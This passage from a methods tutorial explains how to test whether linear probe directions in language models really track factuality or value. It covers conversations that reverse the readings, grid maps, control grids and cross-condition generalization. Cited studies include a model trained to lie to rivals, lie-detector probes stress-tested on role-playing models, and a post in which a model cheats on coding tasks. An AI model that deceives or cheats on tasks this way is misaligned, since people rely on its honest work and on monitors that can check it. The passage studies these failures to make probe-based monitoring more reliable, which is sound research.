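5. Repeat with an unrelated conversation of the same length.

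Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used the first four steps, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They summarize the readings with a margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the output of a logistic regression before σ is applied, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers to question qᵢ. A negative margin means incorrect answers read as more factual than correct ones. Because the score is a sum, comparing question sets of different sizes requires dividing by the number of questions.

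The subtraction cancels anything the conversation adds equally to both answers, but it doesn't cancel a preference for the word "yes". Suppose that correctness adds t to a reading and incorrectness subtracts t, while "yes" adds u and "no" subtracts u. The correct answer's reading minus the incorrect answer's is then 2t + 2u when "yes" is correct and 2t − 2u when "no" is correct, which averages to 2t if each is correct for half the questions. If "no" were correct for 80% of the questions, the average would be 2t − 1.2u. With t fixed at 1, a conversation that raised u from 0 to 2 would move that average from 2 to −0.4, so the direction would appear to reverse even though the model's representation of correctness hadn't changed.

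The unrelated conversation matters because directions also respond to text irrelevant to the question. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before each statement and measured how far it moved the reading. For probes fitted without premises in Llama-2-7B, an unrelated or scrambled premise often moved the reading about as far as a relevant one. Fitting the probes with premises present roughly halved this error on one of the two datasets.

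### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a factuality direction on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with no earlier conversation. They then tested it on held-out questions after a three-turn script in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, and the assistant gives two of them. The correct and incorrect answers separated cleanly before the script. The separation shrank after the first turn and reversed over the next two. A direction fitted on ethics questions also reversed.

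The direction probably tracked which answer the context called for. Training normally rewards factual answers, so this is the factual answer unless a prompt calls for a different one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction on a training set that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, and used the new direction for their main experiments.

### Conversations that still reverse the reading

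Lampinen and colleagues tested the refitted direction on two conversations. One, from earlier published research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had produced them.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly stable in both. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative. The original direction, fitted without opposite day, gave similar results, so the refit had done little to protect the reading. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

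| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is stronger evidence because its labels are less disputable. Whether a language model has experiences is contested, but the "correct" answer in the question set on that topic is a denial. After a conversation in which the assistant plays a conscious being, "you" may also refer to that character, which would change the question's meaning.

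### What the comparisons rule out

Replaying someone else's words might have caused the reversal. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The readings changed in a similar way.

They also replayed a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which part the model was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the assistant criticizes its earlier answers moved the margin back substantially, though it stayed below zero. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would not reverse with each message.

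Stories had much weaker effects. The readings barely moved after the model had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the tested model's name. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readings are more stable when the model is explicitly pretending than when it appears to have taken on a role. But the stories differed from the conversations in content and number of turns as well. Presenting the same claims both in the assistant's own voice and inside a story would isolate the effect of the framing.

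The layer makes little difference. The pattern appeared as soon as factuality became reliably readable, around layers 24 to 26, and mostly persisted in later layers. Model size seems to matter more. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, which may be worse at using context. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, reproduced the opposite-day reversal. But it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so it couldn't be used to test the longer conversations. The evidence from full conversations therefore comes from a few scripts and a single model family.

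The effect of steering can also depend on the preceding conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer and added it to the activations. This pushed answers to the chakras questions toward "yes" when there was no conversation, but toward "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had similar effects in both contexts. Because this direction comes from a different token, the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the factuality readings.

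### Three explanations

**The direction never tracked factuality.** *The Truth Was Never Gone* illustrates this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either. In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be decoded from the model, although this probe also had more training examples.

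Adding opposite-day examples to the training set separates truth from the requested answer, but not from what the character believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers. The chakras conversation may be the first context in which the character's beliefs differ from the facts.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. When they placed true and false answers under the same character prompt in Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Their own probe scored 0.976. Its training data included questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, much like opposite day. It also stayed at or above 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings reversed in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. But von Klinski and colleagues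 used only single-turn prompts. Running their probe through the chakras conversation would be the most informative next experiment.

**The model's represented beliefs may have changed.** Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that GPT-5's stated positions on moral and safety questions shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate, and its choices of action in 40.6%. They didn't measure activations, so their results can't distinguish a changed belief from a changed role. The alternating readings in the scripted argument are evidence against a lasting change, at least in that conversation.

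Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the direction represents what is true for the current role. The scripted argument fits this well, but the readings would also alternate if the direction tracked the expected answer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows that roles do drift. It tracked a direction that distinguishes the default assistant from other characters, and the readings often moved away from the assistant in conversations about philosophy and therapy but stayed stable in coding.

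Giving a model a role doesn't always change its truth readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted models to play historical figures. False claims that the figure would have believed still gave truth readings much like those of other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took readings from the assistant's own answers, which may explain why their results differ.

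Sturgeon and colleagues also offer a behavioral test, in which they made a model assert a false claim and then challenged the claim. Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on a historical character stood by that character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time. A version that had become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training stood by its false claims 56% of the time. Applying the same challenge after a long conversation would help show whether the model is playing a role or has changed in a more committed way.

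Each explanation implies something different for a monitor that finds a false answer reading as true:

| Explanation | What the reading means | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never tracked factuality | The answer fits something that usually accompanies truth | A new direction, fitted where the two come apart |
| Changed beliefs | The model now treats the falsehood as true | An outside check of the facts, since the model isn't lying by its own lights |
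| Truth for a role | The answer is true for the character | A separate measure of the role, or the same question asked in a fresh conversation |

### Refitting at later turns

A team can look for a direction that survives the conversation by refitting at later turns. If δₜ is the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers at turn t, the average margin is

w · δₜ = |w| |δₜ| cos θₜ

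where θₜ is the angle between δₜ and the fixed weights w. The margin shrinks if δₜ gets shorter, but it reverses only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. Both kinds of change occur. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared relevant with random context and found that relevance mainly changed the angle of truth vectors in larger models and their length in smaller ones.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Each direction was most similar to those of neighboring turns, which suggests gradual drift. But the paper included turns with as few as five examples per class, so noise could account for much of the difference between directions. Fitting a direction to each half of a turn's examples and taking the cosine between the two would show how much.

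Refitting can also create a reversal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 system prompts in one Llama model. Probes refitted for each prompt on ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Teams should therefore report the fixed direction alongside the refitted ones, and test any new direction on conversations that weren't used to fit it.

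### Why generic questions can't certify the rest

Inserting a few science questions is not enough to monitor a direction, because they can still read correctly when questions on the conversation's topic do not. In the chakras conversation, the model still answered 95% of general questions correctly when it got every chakras question wrong, and the readings diverged in the same way. Averaging over both kinds of question hides the problem. If 90 generic questions have a margin of 4 each and 10 topic-relevant ones have −4, the average is still 3.2.

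The generic margins may also look more stable than they would at an arbitrary layer, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well it classified generic questions after the conversations they were testing. Their results across layers suggest that this choice didn't create the contrast between generic and topic-relevant questions, but it does make the generic margins weaker evidence of stability.

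Failing a check on generic questions is a reason to stop trusting the direction in that conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues found directions with an unsupervised method, many that had worked without a conversation fell below chance even on generic questions after a long one. Passing the check supports using the direction only for questions unrelated to the conversation. For related questions, a team needs test questions with known answers about the subjects its conversations will cover, asked at the conversation lengths and in the roles it expects.

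## Mapping a direction over a grid of inputs

A grid map records a direction's readings as two or more properties of the input vary together. Most of the checks so far change one thing about the input and test whether the direction still separates two classes. Suppose a team suspects that a direction tracks how good a gamble is. A good gamble combines a high chance of winning with a large prize, so the team writes prompts that pair each of several chances of winning with each of several prizes, then compares the readings across combinations.

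Existing text is a poor source of prompts for the grid because its properties are correlated. Gambles with huge prizes usually have tiny odds, so a direction that tracks prize size would look like one that tracks long odds. Writing a prompt for every combination of odds and prize size removes the correlation.

### Building the grid

1. Choose the properties and at least three values of each. Two values can't show whether a reading rises steadily or jumps.
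2. Write a template with a slot for each property and fill it with every combination. Each combination is a cell.
3. Write several more templates that give the same information in other words.
4. Freeze the direction, its sign, the layer, the token position and the scale before reading any grid prompt.
5. Record one reading per cell and template. Subtract each template's average over all its cells, then average each cell over the templates.
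6. Repeat with control grids that contain the same numbers but give them another meaning.

The token being read has to come after all the slots so that its activation can reflect them. Some templates should mention the properties in the opposite order. Otherwise, the reading may depend more on one property just because its number is closer to that token.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which tests how models choose between a gamble and a sure amount, offers a useful way to write templates. It varies four parts of the prompt independently: how probabilities are worded, how the options are laid out, which scenario sentences appear, and the tone. It words probabilities in five ways, including percentages with "otherwise" for the other outcome and decimals with both outcomes spelled out. One of its prompts also states the gamble's expected value in dollars. A grid map should leave that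 line out, because with it a direction could vary with the printed number without reflecting the probability or the payoff.

Subtracting each template's average matters because differences between prompts can be mistaken for an effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) used a direction that separates realized gains and losses from paper ones, and compared its readings with how much a model wagered. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84.44 Swiss francs larger. After controlling for prompt features such as source and the amount of money involved, the difference was 5.21 francs and no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, changes in the reading and changes in the wager had a correlation of only 0.07.

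### A worked example with probability and payoff

Take the template "You win $X with probability P, and nothing otherwise". The gamble's expected value is P · X, the average winnings per play over many plays. These invented readings rise by 1 whenever the expected value doubles, so r = log₂(P · X / 10):

| Probability | $100 | $200 | $400 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
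| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Column average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

An analysis of variance splits each reading into four parts:

rᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ

The overall average, m, is 2. The row effect aᵢ is the row's average minus m, so it is −1, 0 and +1 for the three probabilities. The column effect bⱼ is the column's average minus m, which is also −1, 0 and +1. These are the main effects, the changes in the average reading associated with one property. The interaction gᵢⱼ is what remains of a cell's reading after subtracting m, aᵢ and bⱼ. For the cell with probability 0.4 and $100, it is 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, and it is 0 in every other cell too, because log(P · X) = log P + log X.

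Lines of equal reading connect cells that have the same value, and in this grid they run along the anti-diagonals, from bottom left to top right. The gambles with $100 at probability 0.4, $200 at 0.2 and $400 at 0.1 all have an expected value of $40 and a reading of 2. The two gambles worth $20 have a reading of 1, and the two worth $80 have a reading of 3.

These lines are more informative than the correlation over the whole grid. The table shows what four kinds of direction would read along the $40 line, and how their readings over all nine cells correlate with log expected value:

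| What the reading follows | $100 at 0.4 | $200 at 0.2 | $400 at 0.1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log expected value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Log payoff alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Log probability plus twice log payoff | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the leading digits | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.98 |

A direction whose reading doesn't depend on probability would still have a correlation of 0.71, which many papers would report as strong. But along the $40 line, where the expected value stays the same, its reading would rise by 2, half its range in the expected-value map.

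The last row shows a weakness in the grid. The values of both properties start with 1, 2 and 4, so a direction that responds to large digits would produce almost the same map. Payoffs of $60, $120 and $240 would help, because their leading digits (6, 1 and 2) don't rise with the payoff.

### Interactions depend on the scale

If the readings followed expected value instead of its logarithm, the grid would look like this, in units of $10:

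| Probability | $100 | $200 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The interaction now accounts for 12.5% of the variance. The bottom right cell is 2.8 above the sum of the overall average and its row and column effects. But the lines of equal reading haven't moved, because stretching or compressing the scale can't make two equal readings differ. So this kind of interaction may reflect only the units of the reading.

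Rescaling can't remove an interaction in which an effect changes sign. The team can test for one by adding a third property, whether the gamble wins or loses money. With "You lose $X with probability P", larger amounts and higher probabilities make the gamble worse, so the readings of a direction that tracks expected value should fall where they previously rose. If the readings rise in both versions, the direction more likely tracks the size of the stakes or of the numbers.

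### Spread within a cell

Readings in a cell differ between templates for two reasons. A template may shift every cell by the same amount, and subtracting the template's average removes that shift. It may also change the pattern of the map, and the readings within each cell then still vary after the subtraction. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of s over T independent templates, the cell's average has a standard error of s/√T. With nine templates and s = 0.6, the standard error is 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish neighboring lines that are 1 apart. With s = 3, the standard error is 1, which is too large to distinguish them reliably.

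Templates can give different maps even when the standard error is small. Suppose that half of them give readings of 2 log₂(P / 0.1), which depend only on probability, and the other half give 2 log₂(X / 100), which depend only on payoff. Their average is log₂(P · X / 10), so the averaged map would be identical to the one in the worked example, even though no template produced it. The team should therefore plot each template's map as well as the average.

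### Control grids

A control grid keeps the numbers but removes the meaning that the direction is supposed to track. For example, "Page 400 of the manual is the start of section 0.2" has the same numbers as one of the gambles, in the same order. A direction that tracks the value of gambles should give a flat map on this grid. If the map has the same anti-diagonals as before, the direction can produce that pattern without a gamble in the input.

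A flat control map is weak evidence if nothing in that template could move the reading. The sentence about the manual may be so far from the direction's usual inputs that every reading is near a fixed value. A better control keeps the gamble's wording but makes the gamble worthless, as in "The game is canceled, but it would have paid $400 with probability 0.2". If its map is also flat, a few prompts that vary the property in words, such as "a terrible bet" and "a wonderful bet", can show whether the direction still responds in this setting.

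### Sweeps over a drug dose

A sweep varies one property while the rest of the prompt stays fixed, so it is a grid with a single row. The best-known example is the painkiller experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, who built directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main axes along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because some readings had responded to things unrelated to emotion.

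Sofroniew and colleagues used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varied the dose from safe to dangerous, and took readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. As the dose rose, the reading for "afraid" increased and the reading for "calm" decreased. They conclude that the directions track the meaning of the prompt rather than surface patterns in its words or numbers.

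The Tylenol sweep alone is limited evidence. A rising number is a surface pattern that a direction could respond to in any sentence. The opposite movement of "calm" adds little if the "calm" and "afraid" directions are roughly opposite. A sentence in which a larger number is reassuring, such as one giving the number of doctors nearby, would provide stronger evidence.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated these sweeps on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with six templates and four emotions. Of the 24 trends, 19 had the expected sign, and 20 had a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with the number. If every sign were an independent coin toss, 19 or more would match only 0.3% of the time. But the four emotions share the same prompts, so the evidence is closer to six independent results than to 24. Five trends had the wrong sign and only four were not that strongly correlated,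 so at least one strong trend had the wrong sign.

The high rank correlations are also easy to produce, because any direction that responds smoothly to the size of a number will have one. Hong describes the readings as cosine similarities, but they range from about −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. The readings must therefore be on some other scale, which probably matters little for their signs but means their sizes can't be compared with the original.

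### Adding a control for rising numbers

Scherbakov and colleagues added the missing control. They ran four sweeps in each of three models, with the reading taken as a cosine at the final token of the prompt:

| Sweep | Amounts | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 1,000–9,000 mg | 9 |
| Cough syrup | 100–900 ml | 9 |
| Ibuprofen | 100–19,200 mg | 14 |
| Steps walked | 1,000–9,000 | 9 |

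The prompts for Tylenol and steps are nearly the same. In both, the user reports the amount, says they feel great and all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting or doing more. As the drug amounts rose, the readings of the plotted directions rose in all three models. Their readings for steps barely changed, as did those of a random direction.

This result is less clean than it looks because of how they chose the directions. For each of their 1,036 directions, they took the change in cosine from the lowest to the highest amount of each drug, averaged the three changes and subtracted the change for steps. They then plotted the two directions with the highest scores in each model. They therefore used the same readings to select the directions and to demonstrate the effect, and the selection favored directions with little or no rise for steps.

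The random direction had no such advantage. As with choosing the best layer, a fair floor has to include the selection. Here, that means building 1,036 directions from stories with shuffled labels and plotting the best two. Avoiding selection would be better still. Their set includes a contrast between calm and fear, which they could have named in advance. Choosing directions on Tylenol and testing them on ibuprofen would also work.

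The comparison shows that the size of the number can't explain the plotted directions' response to Tylenol, because the step counts use the same numbers. The effect of the number depends on what it counts, so there is an interaction between amount and substance. But 9,000 steps is an ordinary walk, while 9,000 mg of Tylenol is more than twice the usual daily limit for an adult, so the directions could track how unusual an amount is instead of how dangerous it is. Testing harmless amounts that are just as unusual, such as 9,000 cups of tea served at a wedding, would help distinguish the two.

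Varying a second property would make the test harder to pass by accident. In "I took {X} mg of Tylenol over the past {D} days", danger rises with the dose but falls with the number of days. A direction for danger should have similar readings for 8,000 mg over two days and 16,000 mg over four, and lower readings when only the number of days increases. A direction for large numbers would have its highest reading when both the dose and the number of days are large.

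### Leaving cells out

Once the team has a map, it can test the pattern on a cell that it didn't use to find the pattern. If there is no interaction, three cells determine a fourth. In the log map, the prediction for $400 at 0.4 is

(0.4, $200) + (0.2, $400) − (0.2, $200) = 3 + 3 − 2 = 4

which is correct. In the map that follows expected value directly, the same sum gives 8 + 8 − 4 = 12, while the actual reading is 16.

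Holding out whole cells matters much more when a team fits the probe on the grid itself. A random split puts prompts from every cell into both training and test data, so the probe can score well by learning how often the label was positive in each cell and recognizing which cell a prompt came from.

A forum post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, reports a gap of this kind. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under the site's rule against text written with language models.) The author gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, coding tasks that it had supposedly failed seven times and could complete by cheating. The grid's 17 cells combined three tasks with different kinds and strengths of emotional steering. Probes read the final prompt token at seven layers and predicted whether the response would cheat.

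| Data left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.80–0.90 |
| One of three sources of data | 0.71–0.82 |
| One whole cell | 0.49–0.52 |

The author concludes that the high scores came from the probe recognizing cells, and that the model has not decided to cheat before it starts writing. The table supports the warning about random splits but not the claim about the model. Responses within a cell differed because of random sampling, which happens after the final prompt token. If they all followed the same prompt under the same steering, their activations at that token were identical, and no probe could have used them to predict which responses would cheat. The held-out score could then show only whether the probe predicted which new cells had high cheating rates, and 17 cells are a small sample for that.

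Recognizing cells may not fully explain the probes' high scores either. A predictor that used only the cell would have an AUROC of 0.75, given the post's cheating rates for its 17 cells and an equal number of responses in each. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.90, so their data must have had different labels or cell sizes, or the activations must have varied within cells.

### Generalizing across conditions

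Each cell in the grid of gambles has a single expected value, so a held-out cell contains only one class and its AUROC is undefined. Holding out cells from both classes solves this. Neuroscientists developed this test to learn how groups of neurons represent several variables at once.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons while monkeys looked at one of four images and then either released a button or kept holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. The context is the current set of rules, which can't be determined from the image alone. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. After finding out that the rules had changed for one image, the monkeys usually responded correctly to the others, so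 they were evidently inferring the context.

Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the neurons represented context in a form that applied to all the images by training a linear decoder on some conditions and testing it on others. They call its accuracy on the held-out conditions cross-condition generalization performance. Testing on new trials from the same conditions would not have been enough, because with enough neurons a linear decoder can separate any four conditions from the other four and do well on new trials even if each condition has a random pattern of activity. Cross-condition generalization performance is at chance for random patterns, but high if the conditions form one cluster per context or lie at the corners of a box with context along one edge. Several variables generalized in this way in the hippocampus and both areas of prefrontal cortex that they recorded.

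With eight conditions, the calculation works as follows:

1. Split the conditions into two groups of four, for example by context. There are 35 such splits.
2. Leave one condition out of each group and train a linear classifier on the other six.
3. Classify trials from the two conditions left out.
4. Repeat for all 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of left-out conditions, and average the accuracies.

For the gambles, the classes could be the three cells worth less than $40 and the three worth more, which gives nine pairs to leave out. Leaving out single cells only tests new combinations of familiar values, so the team has to leave out a whole row or column to test new values.

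As in a transfer matrix, a score well below chance suggests a reversed direction. A score can be high even if the conditions don't share most of their activity. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons while patients chased moving prey on a screen. The ten main axes of the neural maps for the player's own position explained 70.7% of the variance in those maps but only 12.4% of the variance in the maps for the prey's position. Linear decoders trained on one character's position still transferred to other characters. Because the player follows the prey, their positions are correlated, and the analysis has to separate them statistically, which isn't necessary with a crossed grid.

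### Measuring whether differences are parallel

Generalization succeeds when changing a property moves the activations in the same direction wherever the change occurs. Bernardi and colleagues introduced the parallelism score to measure this directly. Suppose that activations have two entries, and that these are the averages for three cells:

- $100 at probability 0.1: (0, 0)
- $100 at probability 0.4: (3, 0)
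- $400 at probability 0.1: (1, 2)

At $100, raising the probability moves the activation by (3, 0). The table shows three possibilities for the remaining cell, $400 at probability 0.4. The last column shows how far apart the two $400 cells are along the direction found at $100.

| Remaining cell | Difference at $400 | Cosine with the difference at $100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
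| (1, 5) | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 2) | (−3, 0) | −1 | −3 |

When the cosine is 0, a direction fitted at $100 would not separate high from low probability at $400, although a probe fitted on all four cells could still separate them perfectly. When the cosine is −1, the direction at $400 is the reverse of the direction at $100.

With n difference vectors, the parallelism score is their average pairwise cosine:

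PS = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) extended the score to properties with more than two values. People in a brain scanner followed one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, for 64 combinations. For each pair of logical rules, 16 pairs of combinations match on the other two rules. Subtracting within each pair gives 16 difference vectors, and comparing every two of these gives 120 cosines to average. The paper's printed formula divides by 16, which would allow scores far above 1. The correct divisor is 120, the number of cosines. Averaging the results for every pair of logical rules gives the score for logic.

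Ito and colleagues compared each brain region's score with the scores from 1,000 shuffles of the rule labels. The regions that passed this test had scores of 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. These are far below 1, but noise in the cell averages lowers the score, so a team should compare the score with the split-half cosine of a single difference. If both are about 0.3, the differences may be parallel, with noise alone lowering the score.

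Cross-condition generalization fits a new classifier for every split, and the parallelism score uses every dimension of the activation, so neither tests a frozen direction. They show whether some direction could have the same meaning across the grid. Checking whether the frozen direction does still requires mapping it over the grid.

### A hidden context in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the monkey task into text. Each line of the prompt contains a made-up word such as "baf" or "teq", a response of "left" or "right", and an outcome in dollars. In each of two contexts, every word has a correct response that pays $25 or $5. All the correct responses reverse when the context changes. The model has to predict the next response. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions of up to 320 trials on each of 11 Llama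 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

They divided the sessions by behavior. In sessions with inference, the model did better than chance on the next word it encountered after its first error in a new context, before it had seen that word's new response. They then sorted correct trials by context, response and outcome, a 2 × 2 × 2 grid, and computed three scores from activations just before the response. This is how well context generalized across the four words:

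| Score for context | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Cross-condition generalization | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |

Word identity could be decoded with about 99% accuracy in sessions with and without inference, and it generalized equally well across contexts. The difference in context was clearest in the higher layers, where cross-condition generalization was 0.814 without inference and 0.916 with it.

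In the main analysis of all 35 splits, Zeng and Wang computed the parallelism score for each of the 24 ways to match the four conditions on one side with the four on the other, and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest score puts even random patterns above 0, so Zeng and Wang computed a baseline by shuffling the activation's entries separately in each condition, which destroys any shared direction. When the design already determines which conditions match on the other properties, a team can use that matching alone and avoid the inflation.

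They also took readings before the current word appeared, where decoding accuracy and cross-condition generalization for context were both about 0.90 without inference and 0.93 with it. They interpret this as a strong representation of context that the model carries from trial to trial. But the conditions describe the coming trial, whose word the model hasn't yet processed, so leaving out a condition removes almost nothing that could affect the activation. The test is then hardly stricter than testing on new trials, which would explain why the two scores are so similar.

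The earlier lines of the prompt are a further difficulty at both positions, because they show which response goes with each word and most of the recent lines come from the current context. A classifier that counts pairs such as "baf left" in those lines might also recover the context and generalize to new conditions. Testing it on the same 16 splits would show how much the models' layers add beyond these counts.

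The comparison between sessions also mixes models. Inference was much more common in larger models, with a correlation of 0.83 between its frequency and the logarithm of model size. Context was also easier to decode in larger models. The significance test shuffled the inference labels across all sessions, so a difference between large and small models could produce the result even if inference made no difference within any model. Shuffling the labels only among sessions of the same model would control for this.

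Zeng and Wang avoid that problem by comparing the same models before and after fine-tuning. Their only training objective was to make the difference vectors for context, response and outcome parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. But the training grouped activations by the true context, which the models normally have to infer, so it may have taught them to recognize the context as well as changing how they represent it.

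## What a map can and cannot show about an internal variable

Suppose the map of gambles comes out as well as it could. The frozen direction's reading rises by 1 whenever the expected value doubles, gambles with the same expected value have the same reading, every template gives this pattern, and the control grids are flat. The team can then say that the reading follows log expected value in these templates, for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4 and prizes from $100 to $400. It can also rule out any explanation that predicts a different pattern, such as the direction responding only to the prize.

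The map alone doesn't support either of the further claims the team usually wants to make: that the model computes the gamble's expected value, and that it uses this value to choose.

### Rivals that predict nearly the same map

Two rules that give similar readings inside the grid can give very different ones outside it. Suppose the reading actually follows the log of the odds of winning, P / (1 − P), plus the log of the prize, rather than log expected value. The three readings on the $40 line would then differ by up to 0.6 instead of being equal, which is easy to miss when readings are noisy. But raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the reading by 3.5, compared with 0.14 under log expected value.

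Crossing probability with prize removes the correlation between them, but other properties still vary with both. In this grid, the fair price of a ticket equals the expected value, and the most valuable gambles are also the ones most people would accept. A direction for willingness to accept could therefore give a map similar to that of a direction for expected value. Varying a third property, such as a stated ticket price, would distinguish the two directions, because a high price makes a gamble less acceptable without changing the expected winnings.

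The model may also track something coarser than the property on the axes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained networks to keep track of a running product of permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. One set of 12 permutations falls into three classes of four. On longer sequences, a transformer named the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact product only 24.98% of the time. A model that identifies the class and picks among its four members at random should be right one time in four, as this one was. Without the class results, the accuracy on the exact product could be mistaken for a sign of a noisy representation of that product, because it is three times the chance rate. The same rule, with no adjustable parameters, predicted the accuracy for other sets of permutations. A numerical prediction like this is much less likely to hold by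 accident than a rising trend. For the gambles, a finer grid would show whether the readings rise smoothly or jump between a few levels such as "poor" and "good".

### How a projection can do the arithmetic

Even a perfect map doesn't show that the model computed an expected value. Suppose that the model only stores the two properties it found in the prompt, with log probability along a vector a and log prize along a vector b:

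h = a log₂ P + b log₂ X + everything else

Projecting this onto a direction v of length 1 gives

r = (a · v) log₂ P + (b · v) log₂ X + a constant

If a · v and b · v both equal 1, the reading is log₂(P · X) plus a constant, which is exactly the map a computed expected value would give. However, the model never combined the two properties; the researcher added their logarithms by projecting the activation onto v.

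The direction v could weight the two properties equally without luck. Suppose v is a difference of means between good and bad gambles, and both log₂ P and log₂ X are higher by 1 on average in the good ones. Then v points along a + b, which gives the two properties equal weight if a and b are perpendicular and equally long. Training a probe to predict log expected value would give the right weights even if a and b didn't meet those conditions. In both cases, the rule for combining the properties comes from the labels the researcher chose.

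The argument also applies beyond logarithms and single vectors. If the activation is a function of P plus a function of X, so is every linear reading of it. A map without an interaction can therefore never distinguish a computed quantity from separately stored inputs.

Stored inputs are a realistic alternative explanation for a map that seems to show an internal variable. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) wrote ten versions of each math question, differing only in one digit, and recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. After Merin subtracted each question's average, a linear probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and above 0.9 in a fourth, where chance is 0.10. In the fourth model, even a color word in an irrelevant sentence could be read almost perfectly. A standard probe, applied to one prompt at a time without the subtraction,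 reached an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27. A team therefore can't rule out stored inputs just because an ordinary probe failed to find them.

Merin proposes a baseline called the copy ceiling, which is the score the same probe gets when it is trained on a list of zeros and ones marking the value of each input. Only a score above this ceiling shows that the activation combines the inputs. For log expected value, the ceiling is a perfect score, because three indicators for probability and three for prize reproduce all nine readings.

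### Evidence from interactions

Better evidence requires a pattern that separate inputs can't produce. The four corners of the grid are enough to test for one:

r(0.4, $400) − r(0.4, $100) − r(0.1, $400) + r(0.1, $100)

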